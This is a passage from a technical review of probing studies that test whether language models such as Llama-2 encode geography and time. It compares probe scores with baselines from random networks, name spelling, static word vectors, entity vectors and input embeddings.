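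### Random models rely on word identity

The clearest comparison of fully and partly random models comes from a study of grammar, *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023). It tested mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two models trained on about 100 languages, on 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task is to predict a grammatical property of one word in a sentence, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". These are the average accuracies, in percent.

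| What the probe reads | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| All weights random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Nothing (always the most frequent answer) | 41.0 | 41.0 |

A fully random network achieves more than half of the trained model's improvement over always giving the most frequent answer. Keeping the trained embeddings adds only 5 to 7 points.

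To find out what the random models' probes were using, Acs and colleagues masked the words around the target or shuffled the order of the sentence. These changes mattered for the trained models but moved the random models' accuracy by less than one point. Probes on the random models also scored about as well as probes on those models' embedding layers. The random models' probes therefore relied mostly on the target word itself and hardly on its context.

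The fully random XLM-RoBERTa scores 3.1 points higher than the fully random mBERT, although both have 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Neither model has learned weights, so the gap probably comes from the tokenizers. XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary has 250,000 entries, compared with mBERT's 118,000, and its tokenizer splits the target words into fewer pieces.

Acs and colleagues decided against using random models as baselines, arguing that such models pick up only low-level patterns like word identity. This is reasonable for a study of how models use context, but for coordinates and dates, word identity is one of the explanations a baseline needs to test. If a random model scores well because a place name contains "Iowa", its score shows how much of the trained model's score might come from the same source.

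### A world map from an untrained network

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) responded to Gurnee and Tegmark in *Position*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference. Under the heading "Are Neural Networks Born with World Models?", they reported that an untrained network could yield a recognizable map.

They took the world places file and kept the places in the ten countries at the top of the FIFA football rankings. To each latitude and longitude they applied the formula

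$$0.5 \times \text{coordinate} + 0.5 \times \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,5)$$

where ε is random noise. They gave these noisy coordinates to a small neural network, along with other features from the file and a large number of purely random ones. The network had one hidden layer with random weights and fewer units than there were inputs. They ran the places through it once, fitted a ridge probe to the hidden activations and plotted its predictions for held-out places. The predictions formed a rough map of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues concluded that a probe can recover a target from a large enough set of activations if a few of the inputs are highly correlated with it.

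That conclusion is correct, but the inputs already contained the coordinates with only a little noise. Halving a coordinate doesn't affect a regression's fit, so each noisy column is equivalent to the true coordinate plus noise with a standard deviation of 5 degrees (2.2 if the 5 in the formula is a variance). If the latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, a regression on the noisy latitude column alone has an R² of at least 625/650, or 0.96. The random layer mixed this column with others, and the probe unmixed them, as expected from the argument about random projections.

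Altmeyer and colleagues meant the noisy coordinates to represent Llama-2's training data, which very probably contained coordinates or close correlates of them. But training data can affect a model's activations only by changing its weights. When Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2, its input was a name without coordinates. The network in the *Position* experiment was untrained and received coordinates as input. The equivalent test with an untrained language model would give a random network only the tokens of each name, and the resulting map could be only as accurate as the information in those tokens allows.

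The experiment therefore shows that random layers pass on information already in their input, not that an untrained language model contains geographic knowledge. If a model's token embeddings already contain some geographic information, a probe may score well even when the layers above them are random, so a high score at layer 20 doesn't show that the first 20 layers computed anything about location.

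### Testing against 100 randomized networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a preprint since revised, tests this possibility with real language-model embeddings. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people in social situations while in an MRI scanner. Without correction for the number of brain regions tested, some regions seemed to predict the emotions shown. As a general safeguard for interpretability research, the preprint proposes running the same analysis on randomized versions of a network and checking whether the real network's result stands out.

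For a probe, the test statistic T can be its score on held-out items. A researcher computes T for the trained network and for B randomized networks, and then calculates

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of randomized networks with } T \text{ at least as high as the trained one}}{B+1}$$

If 4 of 100 randomized networks match or beat the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, however large the gap. The test is valid for any number of randomized networks, and 20 are enough to reach p < 0.05.

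The spatial experiment repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's world places probe on Pythia-160M. Its randomized networks keep the trained token embeddings but have random weights in all the transformer blocks. The trained and randomized networks are therefore identical at layer 0, with an R² of about 0.45. The random blocks gradually reduce R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers do slightly better than the random ones, and the difference becomes clear by the final layers, where Z is about 25. The preprint concludes that the model "eventually learns to encode space explicitly" beyond the geometry in its embeddings.

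A Z-score is the gap between the trained network's score and the average score of the randomized networks, divided by the standard deviation of the randomized scores. A Z-score of 25 rules out a lucky draw of random weights, but the gap in R² may still be small. It would be 0.025 if the randomized networks' R² values had a standard deviation of 0.001, and 0.10 if the standard deviation were 0.004.

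The last-layer comparison is also a weaker test than the preprint's conclusion requires. Random blocks damage the information in the embeddings, so the randomized networks have an R² of only 0.38, while the embeddings alone have 0.45. A trained network with an R² of 0.44 at the last layer would beat the randomized networks by preserving more of the geography in its embeddings, without adding any. The R² needs to exceed 0.45 to show that the trained blocks add something a linear probe can read.

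*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports two experiments that compare BERT-base, an English model, with versions whose weights are all randomized. A probe for whether a film review is positive or negative did far better than chance at every trained layer. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 randomized networks, although the gap tended to widen in later layers. Averaging a random network's activations over a sentence preserves much of the information about which words it contains, and words like "awful" are strong clues to sentiment. In a test for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomized networks. The preprint warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, since much of it is already available in the token embeddings. A trained layer can fail to beat a random network because the random network also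 makes the information easy to read.

The three *Dead Salmons* experiments use different baselines. The spatial one keeps Pythia's trained embeddings, so its 0.38 isn't the score of an untrained language model. The 0.45 at layer 0 may not all come from learned geography either. Some tokens are common in the place names of one country and rare elsewhere, and a probe can learn a typical latitude for such a token even from a random vector. Randomizing the embeddings as well would separate learned geography from token identity. In Acs and colleagues' grammar tasks, doing so lowered mBERT's score by only 6.5 points, which suggests that token identity can account for much of what trained embeddings appear to contribute.

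## What the spelling of a name gives away

A regression can learn roughly where many places are from the letters in their names, without a language model. A spelling baseline measures how well this works by counting short character sequences in each name and predicting the coordinates or date from the counts. A probe on an untrained network can also use clues in the name, as the Iowa example showed, but only after random layers have transformed them.

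### Why names contain clues to place and date

Some strings in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", include part of the answer. Many New York strings contain a borough name or a number. Manhattan's street numbers increase from south to north, so a street number is a clue to latitude. Songs, films and books appear with their creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It", which narrows the release date to that person's career. The headline "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" almost certainly dates from 2020.

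Neighbouring places often share parts of their names. *Helpful Neighbors* (Jones, Sproat and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Houston Mercer Dog Run in New York. Someone who knows how New Yorkers pronounce "Houston" can probably pronounce the dog run's name too, and the paper's system uses neighbouring names in this way to predict pronunciations. A regression can also use this overlap to predict that the dog run is near another New York place with "Mercer" in its name, if that place is in the training data.

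The spelling of a name can also indicate its language. A place name that starts with "Llan" is very likely Welsh, and a surname that ends in "-escu" is usually Romanian. *What's in a Name?* (2007) found that language can be identified more accurately from names than from ordinary words. Last names contain more information per character than first names, which more often occur in several languages. According to *The Secret Lives of Names?* (2019), programs that classify names by ethnicity often use characteristic substrings. One such program, NamePrism, learned from 74 million names to distinguish 39 nationalities.

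Naming habits also change over time. The ending "-ius" was common among Romans, names starting with "Æthel-" were common among Anglo-Saxon nobles, and a name like "Blanche of Castile" suggests medieval royalty. A regression that predicts year of death can learn a typical date for each of these patterns.

### Welsh names that describe the terrain

Some place names describe the land. In the preprint *Terrain signatures in Welsh settlement names*, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) tested whether such names still match the terrain. They compared 101 settlements whose names contain *bryn* (hill) or *mynydd* (mountain) with 139 whose names contain *cwm* (valley) or *pant* (hollow). After they adjusted for geography and settlement characteristics, the first group stood 24.4 metres higher than the second, relative to the land within 2 km (95% interval 10.8 to 38.1).

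Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu tested whether hill names indicate only the region, because such names might be more common in certain parts of Wales. They kept whole blocks of the map out of the training data and compared two models on the settlements in those blocks. One model used location and settlement characteristics, and the other also used whether the name referred to high or low ground. Adding the name information reduced the squared error by 4.63% with 10 km blocks, 6.22% with 25 km blocks and 7.30% with 50 km blocks.

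The gain was uneven and small in absolute terms. With 10 km blocks, the name reduced the error in only three of the five test groups, and the overall root-mean-square error fell from 39.3 to 38.4 metres. Still, the names contain some information about terrain that location doesn't supply.

Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu had to control for region because it could have produced a false link between names and terrain. A coordinate probe is supposed to predict region, so a spelling baseline can use the regional differences in vocabulary that they controlled for. Those differences are probably a much stronger clue to latitude than any word for a hill.

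### How Garg built the spelling baseline

Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name. "Iowa" contains six: "Io", "ow", "wa", "Iow", "owa" and "Iowa". Garg then trained four decoders to predict the target from these counts. One was ridge regression on the counts themselves. The other three were nonlinear and used the counts compressed to 1,024 numbers per name. Two were gradient-boosting models, which add up the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, and the third was a neural network with two hidden layers. For each dataset, Garg selected the decoder with the best R² on validation items taken from the training set, then scored it once on the test items.

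The baseline must use the same strings and the same split as the published probes for the comparison to be fair. Garg used the released training and test sets and checked that the strings matched Llama-2's inputs token for token on all 186,669 rows. Garg also refitted the Llama-2-7B probe for New York City and got an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

Garg computed the confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the test set, drawing items at random with replacement and recomputing R² each time. The spread of these R² values indicates the sampling error. Garg resampled whole building complexes for New York City and whole creators for songs, films and books, because items from the same complex or creator are not independent.

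### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Let T be the target, such as latitude, let I be everything the model receives, and let O be a limited part or summary of that input. Garg defines two reference points:

$$\text{floor} = 1-\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1-\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Var(T | O) is the variance in the target that remains once O is known. The floor is therefore the highest R² that any predictor could achieve from O alone, and the ceiling is the highest achievable from the full input. The headroom is the difference between them. A probe score below the floor is no evidence that the activations contain information beyond O.

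The normalized score U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

It is 0 for a probe at the floor, 1 for a probe at the ceiling and negative for a probe below the floor.

Garg first tried this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a setting where both reference points have exact values. When Garg made the studies noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the target. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it, so the lower R² was not a sign that the model's representation had deteriorated.

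Nobody can calculate exactly how well a town's location could be predicted from its name, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1. Character counts usually identify a name uniquely, so applying the formula literally would put the floor about as high as the ceiling and leave almost no headroom. Garg instead defines the floor as what a decoder can learn from the spelling using only the probe's training items. The headroom is then what the language model could add through its own training or computation.

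### Results for the six datasets

The probe scores in this table are Gurnee and Tegmark's published values for linear probes, with the ordinary split.

| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | 7B probe R² | 7B U | 70B probe R² | 70B U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| United States places | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
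| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

For world places and Llama-2-70B, the calculation is

$$U=\frac{0.91-0.61}{1-0.61}=\frac{0.30}{0.39}=0.77$$

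Predicting latitude from spelling leaves 39% of the variance unexplained and the probe leaves 9%, so the probe's squared error is about a quarter as large. If the standard deviation of latitude is 25 degrees, the root-mean-square error is about 15.6 degrees for spelling and 7.5 for the probe.

Probes with the same R² can differ a lot in U. The Llama-2-7B probes score 0.79 both for historical figures and for songs, films and books, but U is 0.46 for the figures and 0.75 for the titles. At least on this split, the year of death is much easier to predict from a person's name than the release date is from a title and creator. Garg suggests that the floor for titles is low because the split keeps each creator's works together, so a decoder can't learn a date from one of King's novels and apply it to another. The interval for that floor is wide, but U for the 7B model stays between 0.71 and 0.78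 across it.

### Why the world result survives and the New York result doesn't

Spelling is a better predictor for world places (a floor of 0.61) than for New York City (0.33). The New York result fails the test because the probe scores are so low. The 7B score of 0.22 is below the floor's interval, and the 70B score of 0.36 is inside it. A decoder that sees only borough names, numbers and other text fragments can do about as well as the best of these probes.

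This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion, based on the improvement with model size, that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. Garg points out that larger models might instead be making better use of clues in the names. The low scores also fit Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes do only slightly better than chance on a borough kept out of training.

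On world places, both probes score far above the floor, so Llama-2's activations must contain geographic information that the selected decoder could not learn from the spelling of the training names. That information might still be little more than the country each place is in.

A score above the floor also doesn't prove that the model recognizes each place. Llama-2 trained on far more text than Garg's decoders, so it could have learned far more about regional spelling and might use this to guess the region of a town it has never encountered. Inoshita (2026) found a similar difference for personal names in the preprint *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*. When large language models got a person's nationality wrong, they tended to choose a country in the right region. Neural networks trained specifically for the task more often chose a country in the wrong region, and they favoured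 common nationalities. A spelling decoder trained on a much larger list of places, with the test places removed, would be a harder baseline for Llama-2 to beat.

### How much the scores depend on Garg's choices

Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive U. Some names are ambiguous, so the true ceiling is probably lower than 1. If it were 0.95 for world places, U for the 70B model would rise from 0.77 to 0.88. For New York, the 7B model's probe scores below the floor, so its U is negative whatever the ceiling is.

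A better spelling decoder would have the opposite effect. Garg describes the floors as lower estimates, since longer character sequences, more training names or a stronger decoder might raise them. The floor for world places would have to rise from 0.61 to above 0.82 before the 70B probe recovered less than half of the headroom, so the broad conclusion for world places seems fairly safe. The headline result for the 7B model is much more fragile, because raising the floor from 0.45 to 0.56 would bring U down to about zero.

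The comparison may also use a nonlinear decoder on the spelling but a linear probe on the activations. Garg doesn't report which decoder performed best on each dataset, so the size of this effect is unknown for places and dates. Garg's analysis of Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, shows how much the choice of decoder can matter. A linear probe predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.745. The baseline used who had placed each disc but ignored later flips. It scored 0.80 with gradient boosting, which gives the probe a U of −0.30, and 0.76 with a linear decoder, which gives a U of −0.07.

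A nonlinear probe doesn't help with New York places, however. Gurnee and Tegmark's neural-network probes had an R² of 0.204 on the 7B model and 0.312 on the 70B, both lower than the linear probes' scores. On world places, their neural network scored 0.926 on the 70B model, which would raise U to 0.81. The mismatch between decoders is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between the two datasets, although Gurnee and Tegmark didn't try gradient boosting on the activations.

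The intervals account for sampling error in the floor, but not for sampling error in the probe's score or for the choice of decoder. The probe and the baseline are tested on the same places, so a sharper test would resample those places and recompute the difference between the two scores each time. This matters most for Llama-2-70B in New York, where the scores are only 0.03 apart.

### Joining the spelling to the activations

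A more basic weakness of subtracting the floor from the probe's score is that it can hide information that the activations contain and spelling lacks. Suppose that spelling explains 60% of the variance in latitude, and that a layer's activations explain a different 30% and contain none of the spelling clues. Subtraction gives −0.30, so the activations look useless, but a regression that receives both inputs would have an R² of 0.90.

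Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring this contribution directly. Their method trains one probe on the baseline B and another on B joined to the activations H, then compares the two. As Garg shows, for a continuous target and squared error the result is simply the gain in R²:

$$\text{conditional gain}=R^2_{B,H}-R^2_B$$

The activations only need to add information that the baseline lacks, so they are not penalized for discarding information it already contains. The Welsh study used the same approach when it added name elements to a model that already included each settlement's location.

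Hewitt and colleagues were mainly interested in grammar. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a word's identity predicts its tag well. A layer that encoded only the exceptions would score far below a word-identity baseline, even though it contained the information that requires context. They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers above its token embeddings, using those embeddings as the baseline. With subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers. With conditional probing, the information that the embeddings lacked persisted into deeper layers, and only the information already in the embeddings decayed. The two methods gave the same pattern for sentiment and named entities.

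Garg also defines a conditional version of U, which is the conditional gain divided by the headroom. With unlimited data and the best possible predictors, the ordinary U can't exceed the conditional one, because adding the baseline to the activations can't reduce the information available. Before division by the headroom, the two differ by what the baseline adds to the activations.

The two methods gave consistent results on Othello-GPT. Adding the activations to the disc-placement features lowered the accuracy of the black, white or empty predictions by 0.001, so the linear probe's low score correctly indicated that the activations didn't improve on those features. When Garg relabeled the squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.18, and the ordinary U was also high, at 0.93.

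There is less evidence for places and dates. Barenholtz joined fixed word vectors to the activations and found that this raised R² by at most 0.01 for world places and historical figures. Subtraction and conditional probing would therefore give nearly the same result for that baseline. Garg did not run conditional probing with spelling on any of the six datasets.

A joint regression could change the conclusion for New York. The spelling floor there is 0.33, and the Llama-2-70B probe scores 0.36. If both rely on the same borough names and numbers, the joint regression would score about 0.36, and the activations would add almost nothing. If they explain separate parts of the variation in location, the joint score would be about 0.69, and the activations would contain substantial information about the city that isn't in the names. The published scores are compatible with either possibility.

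## Word vectors and the model's own input embeddings

A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from how the word is used in a large body of text. The vector therefore contains information that counts of the characters in a name do not, but it involves no layer-by-layer processing of the name. If a probe on static vectors matched a probe on Llama-2, the Llama-2 probe's high score alone could not show that the model contains more than associations between words.

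### How word counts come to contain geography

An early method, Latent Semantic Analysis, starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph of a corpus. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) built such a table from *New York Times* articles, with 53,263 words and 35,299 paragraphs. They weighted the counts, applied a singular value decomposition and kept the 300 strongest directions, giving each word a vector of 300 numbers. Later methods produce similar vectors in other ways. Word2Vec's skip-gram version trains each word's vector to predict the words around it, and GloVe fits the vectors to co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus.

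Suppose a corpus contains these counts of words near three city names.

| | fjord | krone | monsoon | rupee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stavanger | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Kochi | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. For Bergen and Stavanger it is 96/100, or 0.96, even if no paragraph mentions both cities. For Bergen and Kochi it is zero. If a probe learns from Bergen and other Norwegian towns that their shared contexts go with a latitude of about 60 degrees, it will place Stavanger close to its true latitude of 59. The names of contemporaries also occur near words for the same wars, offices and inventions, so a probe can learn a typical date for those words.

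Real vectors show the same pattern. In Word2Vec, Liétard and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between cities in the same country and 0.24 between cities in different countries. It is less clear how much of this comes from shared vocabulary and how much from texts that mention two cities together. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional models could reproduce maps only when the city names themselves occurred together, while a model that stores individual instances could reproduce them regardless of how often the names occurred together.

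### Maps from word vectors before Llama-2

Louwerse and Zwaan built their map without using coordinates. They computed the similarity of every pair among 50 large American cities and used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. Across three newspapers, one axis of the plane correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, and the other correlated with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points out that such a map has no absolute orientation, so it would fit the similarities equally well with north and south reversed. A regression learns the orientation from the coordinates of its training cities.

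Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used regression to predict hundreds of facts about 260 countries from Word2Vec vectors. Location was the numeric attribute they predicted best. For latitude and longitude, the median distance between a country's predicted and true rank was 7% of the list, compared with 30% for always predicting the mean.

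The same regression did well on international calling codes, with an error of 12%, compared with 27% for predicting the mean. Calling codes follow geography (those starting with 2 are in Africa), so a regression can predict them from regional vocabulary. It did slightly worse than the mean on countries' numeric ISO codes, which run roughly in alphabetical order. A probe's success in decoding a number may therefore come only from the number's correlation with region.

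Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted a ridge regression on 124 cities and tested it on 316 others. The regression predicted positions in three dimensions, so that nearby places on opposite sides of the 180th meridian had similar coordinates. The mean error was 10,040 km with random vectors, about the same as placing cities on the globe at random. It fell to 2,604 km with GloVe trained on 6 billion words, 1,686 km with fastText and 1,437 km with Latent Semantic Analysis.

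The error depended on the kind of context as well as the method. Skip-gram vectors had a mean error of 1,985 km when the context was the five words on either side of the name, and 3,240 km when it was the words grammatically linked to the name. Latent Semantic Analysis, which counts words across whole documents, did best. This fits the idea that the geographic signal comes mainly from a text's topic.

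Most of the methods placed about 90% of cities within 2,500 km of their true position. The extreme errors came mainly from cities that share a name with something more famous, such as Kobe (Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (Otto von Bismarck), because a single vector represents every meaning of the name.

### Small language models against Word2Vec

In 2021, Liétard and colleagues compared Word2Vec with two sizes of BERT, two sizes of RoBERTa and GPT-2. They put each place name into simple sentences such as "He lives in X". They concluded that the language models were not significantly better than Word2Vec.

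Measured by error reduction, BERT-Large beat Word2Vec in three of four comparisons (cities and countries, each with a Lasso and a neural network), though one of those wins disappears if the errors are compared in kilometres. The other four models lost to Word2Vec in all but one of their comparisons. However, Word2Vec was trained on at least 100 billion words of news, and BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of processing a name in context.

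Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the language models in the older studies were too small. They describe the largest, which had 345 million parameters, as 500 times smaller than Llama-2-70B, though the ratio is closer to 200. They also criticized these studies for using only a few hundred well-known cities, but Liétard and colleagues used 3,527.

The objection about size is reasonable, given Godey and colleagues' results for models of different sizes. But size explains only why the language models scored low, and the comparison also showed that fixed vectors could score about as well. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test static embeddings on their own datasets, which were much larger.

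### Averaged word vectors on the released names

Barenholtz ran this missing comparison on the world places and the historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' 300-dimensional vectors and fitted a ridge probe on the released training items. Depending on the set of vectors, 85% to 92% of the places and at least 97% of the figures have at least one word in the vocabulary. He scored each set on the test items it covers.

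| Features | World places, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, averaged | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText, averaged | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Averaged word vectors therefore explain about half the variance without further processing. On world places, however, fastText leaves 41% of the variance unexplained and the Llama-2-7B probe leaves 12%, so fastText's squared error is more than three times as large.

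Barenholtz looked for associations a probe could use by measuring how similar each frequent GloVe word was to every place name and correlating the similarities with the places' latitude and longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to words like "ucla" and "purdue". Southern names were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". Northern names were closer to a mixture of words, including "theorem" and "xerox", that he doesn't try to interpret. Similarity to some of these words had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude, although none of the words is itself a coordinate.

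He also removed the directions spanned by a group of words from the GloVe vectors and refitted the probe. Removing the directions for country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched sets of random words. Removing the directions for words like "north" and "south" lowered R² no more than removing those for random words. The drop for country names is a modest part of GloVe's R² of 0.47 for latitude, so the signal is spread over many kinds of words.

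Averaged vectors don't clearly predict better than the spelling of the name. Garg's spelling baselines, 0.61 for places and 0.60 for year of death, are slightly higher than the best scores for averaged vectors here. But Garg's decoders could be nonlinear, while Barenholtz used only ridge, and the test items differ slightly. A ridge probe on character counts might well score lower than fastText.

Part of the averaged vectors' score may come from words that several names share, regardless of what those words' vectors contain. Konkol and colleagues' random vectors did no better than chance because each city had a unique one-word name. Words recur across names in the released lists, so even random word vectors could help a probe, as in the Iowa example. Running the same probe on random word vectors would measure this contribution.

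Averaging word vectors also discards word order and gives an ambiguous word the same vector everywhere, which makes the baseline weaker than it could be. The handling of apostrophes could weaken it further. Barenholtz treats "Iowa's" as one word, so the most informative word in "Iowa's Dallas County" has no vector if the vocabulary lists only "Iowa".

### One vector for each place or person

Wikipedia2Vec, a set of vectors learned from the English Wikipedia of April 2018, avoids the problem of ambiguous names by giving every article its own vector. Kobe and Kobe Bryant therefore have separate vectors. Training adjusts each article's vector to predict both the articles connected to it by links and the words around links to it. Like GloVe's vectors, these are static, since nothing processes the name.

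Barenholtz found vectors for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and compared all representations only on these items. For places, the R² values below are for latitude first, then longitude.

| Features | Places, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
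| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The first two rows use the same corpus and the same training run, so the difference between them shows how much a probe gains when each vector belongs to the right entity. Llama-2-7B leads the entity vectors by 0.01 on year of death (95% interval −0.04 to 0.05), which is not a statistically distinguishable difference. On places, it leads by 0.11 (0.07 to 0.24).

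Shared words can't explain the entity vectors' scores, because each entity has its own vector. Random vectors would give the probe only noise, so the 0.79 must come from information that training on Wikipedia put into the vectors. The entity result is therefore much stronger evidence than the averaged result for the claim that fixed associations can produce a high probe score.

On places, the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R², but their median error is twice as large. Two sets of predictions can have the same total squared error but very different median errors if one has many small errors and a few huge ones. For example, ten errors of 2,400 km have nearly the same sum of squares as nine errors of 1,000 km and one of 7,000 km. A plausible explanation is that Pythia identifies most places fairly well and gets some badly wrong, while the entity vectors give only an approximate position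 for nearly all of them. Llama-2-7B has both a higher R² and a much smaller median error, so its advantage on places is real.

The comparison favours the entity vectors. Barenholtz matched each place or person to the correct article in advance, whereas Llama-2 has to identify it from the tokens of the name. The world places list also comes from Wikipedia, where an article about a town is likely to link to its county, its country and its neighbours, so its vector is trained on a network of places as well as on prose. Barenholtz therefore calls the entity vectors an existence proof rather than a fair competitor to the transformer.

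The fixed vectors' advantages limit what the result shows about Llama-2. But nobody would call these vectors a model of the world, and they still give an R² of about 0.8 for both place and time, so an R² at that level isn't enough to show that a language model has one. Llama-2's extra precision on places needs a separate explanation, and country membership is an obvious candidate.

The items in this comparison are also easier than the rest. A probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on all the training places, has an R² of 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on test places that have an entity vector, but only 0.70 and 0.71 on places without one. For figures, R² drops from 0.82 to 0.68, partly because the figures without a vector died within a narrower range of years. Scores for other representations drop by similar amounts, so the ranking is probably sound even though the scores are higher than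 they would be on the full test set.

Llama-2-7B is the largest model Barenholtz tested. He notes that the strongest claims concern much larger models, which might have a clearer advantage.

### What the model's own embeddings contain before the first layer

A language model's own token embeddings are also static vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark began probing at layer 1, so their curves don't show how well these embeddings predict a position. Barenholtz tested this with two additional probes. One reads layer 0 at the last token of the name, and the other, the input mean, reads the average embedding of all the name's tokens. The R² values below are for the test items that GloVe covers.

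| Features | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B, input mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, chosen layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, input mean | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, chosen layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

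The layer-0 scores for places are surprisingly high. In Pythia's tokenizer, 97% of the names have more than one token and the median is three, so this probe usually reads only the end of a name. But a name that ends in "County" is probably American, and one that ends in "station" may well be British, given the imbalance in the list. Some of the layer-0 score may therefore come from token identity rather than from geography that the embeddings learned.

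Some of the rise in accuracy across layers might come simply from attention bringing earlier tokens of the name to the last position. If that were the whole explanation, the input mean should do about as well as the best layer. In the table, R² for latitude in Llama-2-7B rises by 0.39 from layer 0 to the chosen layer, and the input mean accounts for only 0.04 of this. For year of death, it accounts for 0.21 of a rise of 0.47. In Pythia, pooling the tokens likewise produces about a tenth of the rise for places and half for dates. First names and titles are probably better evidence of a person's era than the final fragment of a surname.

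The rest of the rise depends on computation in the layers. The *Dead Salmons* experiment did not establish whether Pythia-160M's trained layers add geographic information beyond what its embeddings contain, but Llama-2-7B's layers clearly do.

But the rise doesn't show what the layers compute. An average can't distinguish "New York" from the same two words in another context, while a transformer can combine the tokens, recognize the entity and retrieve what it has stored about it. The first two rows of the Wikipedia2Vec table show a similar rise without any layers, as replacing the words of a name with the vector of the correct entity raises the latitude score from 0.61 to 0.79. The curve would therefore be expected to rise if the early layers identify the entity and retrieve its associations, whether or not those associations form a map.

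When Gurnee and Tegmark put ten random tokens before each name, R² fell. This is further evidence that the probe reads the result of processing in context, because the prefix would not change the layer-0 activation at the name's last token or the mean of the input embeddings over the name.

The fall has two possible causes. The random tokens may interfere with the model's recognition of the entity, or the information may survive but be harder for the probe to read because the random tokens add variation. Training a probe on names without a prefix and testing it on names with one would not distinguish these causes either, since both would lower its score. Either way, the model's representation of a place is less fixed than an entry in a table of vectors.

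### Subtracting the word vectors from the activations

Barenholtz also tested how much of the probe's performance depends on structure that activations share with static embeddings. Let S be the table of static vectors, with 300 columns, and A the table of activations at one layer. The test has three steps.

1. Fit a linear map B on the training items, using ridge regression, so that SB predicts the activations as well as possible. The map receives no coordinates or dates.
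2. For all items, subtract the prediction to get the residual A − SB.
3. Fit a new probe to the training items' residuals and score it on the test items' residuals.

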